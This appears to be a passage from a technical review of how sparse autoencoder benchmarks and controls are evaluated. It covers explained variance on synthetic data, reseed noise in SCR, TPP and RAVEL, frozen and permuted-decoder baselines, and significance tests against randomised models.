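Korznikov and colleagues used simpler synthetic data to test explained variance, which also depends on the decoder. Each vector has 100 dimensions and combines about 20 of 3,200 random feature directions. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so it could in principle represent every feature. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

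In the more realistic version, some features were about 20,000 times as frequent as others. All four architectures explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent.

The low figures are less surprising when features are weighted by how often they occur, because the autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most frequent ones. In the distribution the researchers used, the most frequent 7 to 9 percent of features account for 50 to 59 percent of occurrences, and the most frequent 43 percent account for nearly 99 percent. Three of the autoencoders thus missed over 90 percent of the features but perhaps less than half of the occurrences. The rare features they missed can still matter a great deal to someone looking for a rare behaviour, and explained variance is a poor indicator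 that such features are missing.

When all features were equally common, so that frequency could not explain the results, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. The other three architectures recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), even though they explained about 67 percent of the variance.

A rough calculation shows how an autoencoder can reconstruct well without the right directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best one typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with any given vector. Subtracting the best-fitting multiple of it removes 0.34², or about 12 percent, of the squared length. Repeating this on the remainder, 20 times in total, leaves 0.88²⁰, or about 8 percent, so 20 random directions could explain about 90 percent of the variance. An ordinary encoder cannot choose directions one after another like this, but the example shows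 that high explained variance is weak evidence of correct directions when there are many directions for each dimension.

Matching Pursuit autoencoders choose directions one after another, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the pattern that this calculation predicts. On SynthSAEBench-16k, these autoencoders had the highest explained variance of the five architectures but poor GT-MCC and GT-F1. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, reconstruction improved while both quality measures fell. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents but poor reconstruction, so ranking the architectures by explained variance would have put them near the bottom. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained directly on the activation vectors.

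The recovery rates that Korznikov and colleagues report may partly reflect how they trained the autoencoders. They also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench, measuring the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent. With 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.644, BatchTopK 0.322 and Matryoshka 0.309. Matryoshka came last here but first in the experiments of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* gives its GT-MCC in those experiments as 0.78. The two measures differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but Matryoshka's change in rank suggests that training settings matter as much as the architecture.

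TopK's advantage also did not carry over to real activations. On Gemma-2-2B, frozen versions of TopK remained competitive with the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on their synthetic data was an artefact of the simplified setup.

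## Does noticing damage make a benchmark reliable?

When Chanin shuffled an autoencoder's decoder, its SCR and TPP scores fell to about zero, although three runs were too few to confirm the fall in TPP. In the same May 2026 paper, he advises researchers not to use either benchmark. The benchmark he found most reliable, sae-probes, gives the same score with any decoder. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, from November 2026, still reports both SCR and TPP.

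A benchmark can detect gross damage and still be unable to rank good autoencoders. Suppose a benchmark gives 0.2 to every autoencoder with correctly paired decoder directions and 0 to every other autoencoder. It would detect a shuffled decoder every time but could not rank two trained autoencoders. Researchers who develop new architectures need that ranking, and the differences they look for are usually far smaller than the effect of a shuffle.

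A benchmark can also detect one kind of damage and miss another. In an appendix to SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compared autoencoders for Pythia-1B with autoencoders for the same model before any training. The autoencoders for the trained model scored clearly higher on sparse probing and SCR, but those for the untrained model scored higher on TPP. They warn against comparing TPP across models, because probes on the untrained model start out less accurate. However, lower starting accuracy leaves less room for the drop in accuracy that TPP measures, so it does not obviously explain a higher score.

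### How much do scores vary between identical runs?

Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The seed controls random choices in the evaluation, such as which latents autointerp tests. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Benchmark | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
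|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 5) | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| sae-probes (k = 5) | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| TPP (N = 10) | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 |
| SCR (N = 10) | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |

The last column applies when a researcher evaluates two autoencoders once each. If one score has variance σ², the difference between two independent scores has variance 2σ². Chanin had only an estimate of σ, the standard deviation s from five runs, so he used the t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. Its cut-off at the 5 percent level is 2.776, which gives

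smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Suppose two autoencoders score 0.800 and 0.805 on sae-probes. With s = 0.002, the scores would have to differ by 0.008 to conclude that the second is better, but they differ by only 0.005. On TPP, an autoencoder would have to score about 0.064 to be reliably better than one that scores 0.025.

Averaging repeated runs lowers the threshold. By Chanin's formula, it is about 2.3s with three runs of each autoencoder and 1.5s with five. He gives 1.6s and 1.0s instead, which would make some unreliable differences look reliable. He also writes that s varies by up to a factor of about two between autoencoders, but his tables show a wider range. For TPP at N = 10, s is 0.003 on GPT-2 small and 0.015 on the Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16,384 latents.

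The percentages exaggerate the contrast between benchmarks. TPP's standard deviation is 0.010, close to the 0.009 for sparse probing with a single latent, which has a coefficient of variation of only 1.2 percent. TPP looks much noisier because its mean is near zero. Comparing the noise with the differences between autoencoders is more useful. The two Gemma Scope autoencoders average 0.287 and 0.174 on SCR, a gap more than three times the threshold. On sae-probes they average 0.806 and 0.800, a difference too small to detect with a single run of each.

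RAVEL's low noise depends on averaging its two parts. The standard deviation is 0.019 for the cause score and 0.018 for the isolation score. If the two scores varied independently, the standard deviation of their mean would be about 0.013, but it is only 0.001. Their errors must therefore cancel almost completely, probably because edits that change more of the targeted answers also disturb more of the others.

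A benchmark score can have low noise without being meaningful. The L0-matched random autoencoder's RAVEL scores had a spread of only 0.002, even though the autoencoder is useless.

Some errors also do not appear as reseed noise. Researchers often test a latent by removing it at the token where it fires most strongly and measuring how much the language model's output changes. Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that this token depends on the autoencoder. Noël trained six autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B from the same initial weights, so that each latent had a counterpart in the others. A latent and its counterpart fired most strongly at the same token in only 13.9 percent of comparisons, against 3.5 percent expected by chance.

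Apparent differences between the six autoencoders in a latent's effect accounted for 7.6 percent of the variance in the results. That share fell to about zero when Noël measured all of them at the same tokens. A permuted decoder could not reveal this dependence on the choice of tokens, because it keeps the trained encoder and therefore the same tokens. Noël removed single latents, so these numbers do not apply to SCR and TPP, which remove groups of latents.

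### Do scores rise during training?

An autoencoder should get better as it trains. If its benchmark score falls during training, a less trained version scores higher than a more trained one. This is similar to a benchmark failing because a degraded control scores higher than the intact autoencoder.

Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 50 or 100 active latents per token. He trained each on 1.5 billion tokens and saved 28 checkpoints. Scores for sparse probing, sae-probes, autointerp and RAVEL disentanglement rose during training for all four autoencoders. TPP rose or fell depending on how many latents the evaluator removed. The table gives the change in TPP per billion tokens, starting at 100 million tokens.

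| Latents removed | BatchTopK, 50 active | BatchTopK, 100 active | Matryoshka, 50 active | Matryoshka, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.010 | +0.028 | +0.025 | +0.039 |
| 50 | −0.048 | −0.029 | −0.021 | −0.021 |
| 500 | −0.030 | −0.062 | −0.026 | −0.046 |

SCR at its usual setting of N = 10 fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens for the two BatchTopK autoencoders, but did not fall for the Matryoshka ones. The larger decline totals about 0.09 over the remaining 1.4 billion tokens.

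Each slope is estimated from 24 checkpoints. If reseed noise were the only source of variation between them, the two SCR declines and all four TPP declines at N = 500 would be at least five standard errors from zero. The two Matryoshka declines at N = 50 are less certain because they would be only about two standard errors from zero.

Chanin's summary goes further than these results. He lists a decline in score among TPP's failures at standard settings, but at N = 10 the score rose for all four autoencoders. He also writes that the declines imply an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one, but the slopes begin at 100 million tokens, so they show only that a less trained autoencoder can score higher than a more trained one.

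This distinction helps reconcile his results with those of Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who introduced SCR and TPP. As a sanity check, they tested whether the scores improved during training, and on average both did. But the first 20 million of their 200 million training tokens produced 85 percent of the final SCR score. The check therefore mostly compared untrained autoencoders with slightly trained ones, and a score could pass it and still decline later in training.

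It is also possible that some autoencoders really do get worse at what SCR measures. Longer training improves reconstruction, but the pressure for sparsity also rewards feature absorption, in which specific latents take over part of a general latent's work. Removing a fixed number of latents then removes less of the concept. Ghosh and colleagues measured both SCR (with N = 20) and absorption for autoencoders on Qwen3-8B. The table compares those trained on 5 million tokens with those trained on 500 million:

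| Autoencoder and target L0 | SCR, 5M → 500M tokens | Absorption, 5M → 500M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, 80 | 0.282 → 0.180 | 0.026 → 0.120 |
| BatchTopK, 160 | 0.273 → −0.012 | 0.053 → 0.129 |
| JumpReLU, 80 | 0.336 → 0.206 | 0.010 → 0.167 |
| JumpReLU, 160 | 0.301 → 0.158 | 0.029 → 0.059 |
| Matryoshka, 80 | 0.290 → 0.372 | 0.018 → 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, 160 | 0.334 → 0.323 | 0.095 → 0.021 |

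SCR fell sharply in the four cases where absorption clearly increased, and held up in the Matryoshka autoencoders, whose nested dictionaries help prevent absorption. Chanin found the same difference between BatchTopK and Matryoshka, but did not measure absorption. This suggests that the decline reflects a real change in the autoencoders, but the evidence is far from conclusive, because Ghosh and colleagues found no significant change in SCR on Gemma-2-2B, the model Chanin used. If a benchmark is supposed to measure the pairing, a decline during training is therefore weaker evidence against it than a failure to detect a shuffled decoder would be. Shuffling certainly breaks the pairing, whereas more training may improve some properties and harm others.

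The size of the edit may also affect TPP scores. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) notes that TPP subtracts one fall in accuracy from another, so methods that change the activations more score higher. The paper therefore rescales the edits to equal size before comparing two methods. If longer training spreads a concept over more latents, removing 50 of them would change the activations less and could lower the score. Nobody seems to have tested this on Chanin's checkpoints.

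### Can benchmarks separate similar autoencoders?

To measure how well each benchmark separated the four autoencoders, Chanin divided the spread between their average scores by the fluctuation between checkpoints. This signal-to-noise ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error and between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes. For SCR with up to 20 latents removed, it was 3.5 to 3.9, higher than for RAVEL disentanglement (2.6) or autointerp (1.8). Karvonen and colleagues also report that SCR shows clear differences between architectures. The main doubt about SCR is therefore whether the differences it measures reflect the quality of the autoencoders.

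These four autoencoders differ a great deal, whereas researchers often compare small variations on one design. Chanin therefore trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many inner dictionary sizes the training loss included at each step, from one to four. He trained each variant from three random seeds on 300 million tokens and used nine checkpoints from each run, for 108 scores per metric. He then split the variance of the scores into three parts:

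share due to variant = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_checkpoint)

V_variant is the variance between the variants' average scores, V_seed is the variance between training seeds within a variant, and V_checkpoint is the variance between checkpoints within a run. In a simulation with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials, so 0.20 served as the threshold for a reliable signal.

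Only seven of the 34 metrics passed. Three measure reconstruction, and one is the fraction of latents that ever fire. The other three are sae-probes with one latent (a share of 0.27), sae-probes with five latents (0.25), and RAVEL disentanglement (0.25). SCR and TPP did not pass at their usual settings, with shares of 0.09 and 0.10.

The simulation treats all 108 scores as independent, but checkpoints from the same run share that run's luck. A stricter test first averages the checkpoints in each run, then asks whether the variants differ more than the seeds do:

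F = 3 × V_variant / V_seed

With four variants and three seeds, F must exceed 4.07 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The published shares give an F of about 10 and 8 for the two sae-probes scores but only 2.9 for RAVEL, so the evidence that RAVEL separates these variants is weak. TPP with 500 latents removed easily exceeds the threshold, and the same variant scores highest with all three seeds, although its share is only 0.05. However, the TPP score declines during training, so it may rank the variants consistently but incorrectly.

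Nine of the 34 metrics had a different winner for each of the three seeds, including SCR and TPP at their usual settings and sparse probing with one latent. Chance alone would produce three different winners three times in eight, or for about 13 of the 34 metrics, so Chanin treats the result as an illustration and not as separate evidence.

Nobody knows how much the four variants differ in quality. If they are about equally good, a benchmark's failure to separate them is not a flaw. But a researcher who trains each variant once and picks the highest SCR score will mostly be choosing a lucky training run. Rerunning the evaluation with a new seed would not help, because the trained autoencoder would be the same.

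Adding test data does not guarantee a better ranking either. *Signal and Noise* (2025) studied language model benchmarks and found that 1,000 school science questions from ARC Easy were better for choosing between models than all of MMLU, a general knowledge test about ten times as large. Chanin attributes the reliability of sae-probes to both its 113 datasets and its more careful probe training, but he did not test the two separately.

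### Six benchmarks, four tests

The table combines these results with the shuffled-decoder scores and the ground-truth correlations from earlier sections. The synthetic probing tasks resemble the two probing benchmarks but don't exactly reproduce either. RAVEL is the only benchmark that has passed every test run on it, but SAEBench's version works only with Gemma models.

| Benchmark | Detects a shuffled decoder | Tracks ground truth | Improves with training | Low reseed noise |
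|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | No | Mostly, on similar synthetic tasks | Yes | Yes with k = 5, less so with k = 1 |
| sae-probes | No | Not tested directly | Yes | Yes |
| Autointerp | No | Not tested | Yes | Yes |
| TPP | Probably, but three runs were too few | No at N = 10 | Yes at N = 10, no at N = 50 or more | No at N = 10 |
| SCR | Yes | Partly at N = 10, reversed at N = 50 or more | No for two of four at N = 10 | Moderate |
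| RAVEL disentanglement | Yes | Not tested | Yes | Yes |

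## How should controls be chosen and reported?

RAVEL can detect a shuffled decoder, but researchers still need a suitable control to judge whether a given RAVEL score supports a given claim. They can choose one in six steps:

1. State the claim. "This autoencoder works" is too vague to test, but "removing the gender latents makes the classifier less biased" is specific enough.
2. Find the component that the claim depends on. The gender claim depends on the pairing, because the edit subtracts the decoder directions of latents that fire on gendered words.
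3. Damage only that component. For the pairing, this means shuffling the decoder.
4. Match everything else, including L0, the number of latents and the size of any edit. If the researcher picked the best of 16,384 latents, the control should get the same choice.
5. Repeat the evaluation with several seeds, and build the control several times, because a single shuffle may be unusual.
6. Report the score beside the control's score, with the spread of each and the number of runs.

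The right control depends on the claim:

| Claim | Control | What to match |
|---|---|---|
| Training made the latents good detectors | L0-matched random autoencoder | Number of latents, L0, way of selecting latents |
| Removing certain latents removes a concept | Permuted decoder | Number of latents removed, way of selecting them |
| One latent has a special effect on the output | Other live latents | Size and position of the edit |
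| A good score requires learned decoder directions | Frozen decoder | Training data, L0, quality of tuning |
| The latents show what the language model learned | Randomised language model | Text, architecture, autoencoder training |

A full report of Chanin's SCR result would include the scores for the trained autoencoder (0.208 ± 0.025) and the permuted decoder (−0.002 ± 0.039). It would also note that both spreads come from three evaluation seeds and, apparently, a single shuffle.

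### The frozen-baseline checklist

Korznikov and colleagues offer a checklist for anyone who claims that standard metrics show a new kind of autoencoder has learned meaningful features:

1. Train the three frozen baselines alongside the new autoencoder, with the same data and hyperparameters. Use covariance-matched directions for the frozen decoder and uniform ones for the other two.
2. Evaluate all four autoencoders on the metrics that are supposed to support the claim.
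3. Use several seeds where feasible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Read the gap on each metric separately, without reducing them to a single pass or fail.

Their results for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B show why the last step matters:

| Metric | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.887 ± 0.000 | 0.812 ± 0.001 | 0.075 |
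| Probing, k = 1 | 0.806 ± 0.032 | 0.758 ± 0.037 | 0.048 |
| Probing, k = 5 | 0.900 ± 0.016 | 0.823 ± 0.031 | 0.077 |
| RAVEL | 0.512 ± 0.011 | 0.509 ± 0.010 | 0.003 |

A single verdict would hide differences between the metrics. The gaps on explained variance and five-latent probing are statistically significant, but with only three runs, the gap on single-latent probing is not. The RAVEL gap is uninformative because hardly any editing takes place at this layer.

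The checklist should be extended to have researchers read the gaps separately for each baseline. Baselines may also need separate tuning, because one can collapse under shared hyperparameters, as a frozen decoder for Llama-3-8B did. The paper does not follow the checklist's third step everywhere, because its automated interpretation scores come from single runs.

### A test against randomised models

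*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) turns the comparison with a randomised model into a hypothesis test. It treats false results like the salmon's as the easy case, since a standard correction for the number of tests removes them. A harder case is a score far above chance but no higher than the same method gets on a random network.

The test has three steps:

1. Run the interpretability method on the trained model and record its score.
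2. Randomise the model's weights, run the whole method again and record the new score. Do this B times.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the trained model's) / (B + 1).

If training made no difference, the trained model's score would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. Its chance of being the highest would be 1/(B + 1), which is the smallest p-value the test can give.

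Suppose B = 19 and an autoencoder trained on the real language model has an interpretation score of 0.86. If the 19 autoencoders for randomised models all score below 0.86, then p = 1/20 = 0.05. If one of them scores 0.87, then p = 2/20 = 0.10. With 19 randomised models, the result is significant at the 5 percent level only if the real model's autoencoder scores higher than all the others. A score of 0.99 would also give p = 0.05, so a report should include the size of the gap between the real model's score and the randomised models' scores.

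The paper applies the test to probes, with B = 100:

- Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but no layer was significantly better than the randomised models.
- Probes for parts of speech beat the randomised models only in the middle layers. The other layers do contain this information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers.
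- Probes for the latitude and longitude of places explained about 45 percent of the variance from the embeddings of Pythia-160M alone. After random layers, the figure fell to about 38 percent. The trained model's final layers were about 25 standard deviations above that null.

Dead salmon results can remain even when the null models have fully random weights, because a test at the 5 percent level still lets through up to one random model in 20. The paper's claim that none can remain is therefore too strong. Multiple comparisons, the problem in the original salmon study, can also produce false positives. A researcher who tests 12 layers separately has up to a 46 percent chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. A Bonferroni correction would require p to be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004, which takes at least 239 randomised models. A solution that needs less compute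 is to take the best layer's score from the trained model and from each randomised model, and run one test on those scores. The same approach works for a researcher who reports the best of thousands of latents.

### Controls that are too easy to beat

A low p-value means little if the null is unrealistic. For example, *PhysSAE* (September 2026) trains autoencoders on neural networks that solve physics equations, and looks for latents whose activations follow a physical quantity across space and time, such as the steepness of a shock wave. One possible control shuffles the quantity's values across the points. Every concept in the study exceeded this control by more than five standard deviations.

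Shuffling is a poor control here because it turns a smooth quantity into noise. The study measures correlations on 4,000 points. At that sample size, a shuffled quantity's correlation with a given latent has a standard deviation of about 1/√4000, or 0.016, so a correlation of 0.08 is five standard deviations from zero. Different smooth functions often correlate far more strongly than that. Between −1 and 1, x and x³ have a correlation of 0.92, so a latent that only tracked the position x could easily be mistaken for a detector of x³.

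*PhysSAE* therefore builds its null distribution from other networks. For each equation in the main analysis, it applies the same method to five untrained networks and 15 networks trained on other equations. A result passes if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the 20 networks' scores. The best latent passed for 13 of 25 concepts, and a probe on the whole layer passed for 16. No latent passed for the heat equation, whose solution is very smooth. For shock steepness in the Burgers equation, a model of fluid flow, the probe explained 85 percent of the variance, against a threshold of 42.5 percent.

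The 95th-percentile rule is slightly more lenient than the test above. The 95th percentile of 20 scores is usually calculated as a value just above the second-highest score, so a trained network can pass even if one null network scores higher. The p-value would then be 2/21, or about 0.095.

The researchers also fixed five predictions before training networks on three new equations, so they could not choose a favourable threshold afterwards. The main prediction was that a network represents the individual terms of its own equation. All five predictions held, and 23 of the 24 individual checks passed. For one version of the Burgers equation, a probe explained 99.1 percent of the variance in the diffusion term, against a threshold of 14.9 percent.

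The study compares the effect of removing a concept's latent with the effect of removing latents that don't follow the concept but change the network's output by about the same amount. Without this match, a latent could seem important only because removing it has a large effect everywhere. When a concept's latent was removed, 48 to 49 percent of the change in output occurred in the fifth of the domain where the concept was strongest. For the matched latents, 21 to 26 percent occurred there, close to the 20 percent expected if the change were spread evenly.

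### Permuted matches, rotations and random latents

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, the November 2026 comparison of matched latents described earlier, edits an image model. A pair passes if the squared difference between the effects of removing each latent is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first latent's effect.

One of its controls pairs trained latents with latents from autoencoders that have random, frozen decoders. None of the 3,200 such pairs in each setting passed. However, these autoencoders have two to five times as many active latents as the trained ones and reconstruct less accurately, so the random directions may not be the only reason for the failures. Permuting the matches avoids this problem because it leaves both autoencoders as trained. None of the 4,608 pairs in that control passed.

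The permuted matches are well matched but still easy to beat. At the layer where the edit takes place, the difference between two latents' contributions, relative to the squared size of the first, is

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two latents' decoder directions, ρ measures how well their activations agree, and r is the ratio of their activation sizes. Even at the best value of r, the error cannot be below 1 − c²ρ². An error of 0.25 or less therefore requires cρ to be at least 0.87. Two latents paired at random usually have nearly perpendicular directions, so they almost never reach that value. The result shows that the test does not pass arbitrary pairs. A harder control would pair each latent with its second-closest match.

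The researchers also checked the test on altered copies of the trained autoencoders. In one copy, they reordered and rescaled the latents without changing what any of them contributes, and all 640 pairs passed, as they should. In the other, they kept the decoder directions but moved the encoder weights to different latents, which mismatches each latent's encoder and decoder weights, just as permuting the decoder does. None of the 640 pairs passed, even though every pair's decoder directions matched perfectly.

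*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, also from November 2026, expresses each latent's vectors as a combination of up to 32 latents' vectors from another seed. It tests how well these combinations reproduce a graph of the influences between latents in neighbouring layers. The combinations reproduced 57 percent of the graph, measured by squared size, compared with 22 percent when each latent had at most one counterpart. One control combined the same number of randomly chosen latents, and the other kept the fitted combinations but relabelled the latents. The fitted combinations did better than every draw of both controls.

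The random combinations use as many latents as the fitted ones, but they were not chosen by a search. The model has 512 dimensions, so 32 random directions capture about 6 percent of a vector's squared length. The best match among 16,384 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.175 with a given vector and removes about 3 percent of its squared length, so 32 search steps would capture roughly 60 percent. Part of the fitted combinations' advantage could therefore come from the search. Fitting new combinations to the vectors from the paper's third control, the random rotation described earlier, would show how much the search can achieve without any real correspondence between the autoencoders.

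*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, studied a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price movements that option prices imply. The usual analysis found five families of concepts that reappeared across seeds. The researchers then changed the latents for each family and compared the effect on the forecast with that of changing matched random latents from the same autoencoder. Only the family that describes how an option's agreed price compares with the market price passed this test, with an effect 4.49 times that of the random latents.

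Probes could still predict four of the other concepts from the latents, explaining 27 to 49 percent of their variance, but there is no sign that the network uses these concepts for its forecasts. The paper also reports an interaction between two families with p = 0.030, meaning that eight or nine of 300 random pairs of latents had an effect at least as strong. If the researchers tested more than one interaction, this result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

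### Cost, coverage and the low bar

Controls add computing time. At the 12 hours per autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues needed, three baselines with three seeds each add 108 hours to the 36 hours for three runs of the new autoencoder. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that its tests need not take much computing time, because many methods require no retraining. Sparse autoencoders are an exception, because researchers have to train a new one for each randomised language model. A test with 19 randomised models (B = 19) would therefore take another 228 hours at this size.

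Shuffling a decoder requires no training, so a researcher could score 19 different shuffles and apply the same formula for p. This would take 19 evaluations and would also show how much the result varies between shuffles. Using small networks also saves computing time. *PhysSAE* ran all its experiments, including the null networks, in about three and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

A second objection is that no single control covers every claim. The null networks in *PhysSAE*, for instance, cannot rule out that a layer just before the output simply repeats the output. The researchers checked this by predicting each term of the equation from position, time and the network's output. These predictions explained 81 to 96 percent of the variance for the terms that describe movement with the flow, so the probe's success on those terms is weak evidence about the hidden layer. For the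 diffusion terms, they explained only 36 to 70 percent, against about 99 percent for the probe. Researchers can respond to the objection by limiting their claims to what the controls cover. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks them to state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open.

The most serious objection is that a random baseline is easy to beat. One network in *PhysSAE* failed to solve its equation, with a relative error of 98 percent, yet its best latents beat the null networks on all four concepts. Comparison with a random baseline also cannot distinguish between two explanations that both fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that uses only A predicts every output correctly, and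 so does one that uses only B. To discover that both units matter, a researcher has to intervene, for example by setting A to 1 when the input is 0 and then doing the same with B.

For practical uses, the relevant comparison is usually with a supervised method. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that improving on existing methods in a practical task would be an alternative source of evidence for sparse autoencoders. They compared autoencoders with existing methods on probing with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differ from the training data. Korznikov and colleagues cite other studies in which simpler methods often outperformed autoencoders on practical tasks.

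A random control shows whether training produced the autoencoder's score, but a supervised baseline is needed to show whether the autoencoder is the best tool for the job. On the synthetic data described earlier, supervised probes detected the features better than the best autoencoders. A probe is therefore the better choice for someone who has labels and only wants to detect a known concept. An autoencoder may still be useful for finding unlabelled concepts, but neither comparison measures how well it does that.
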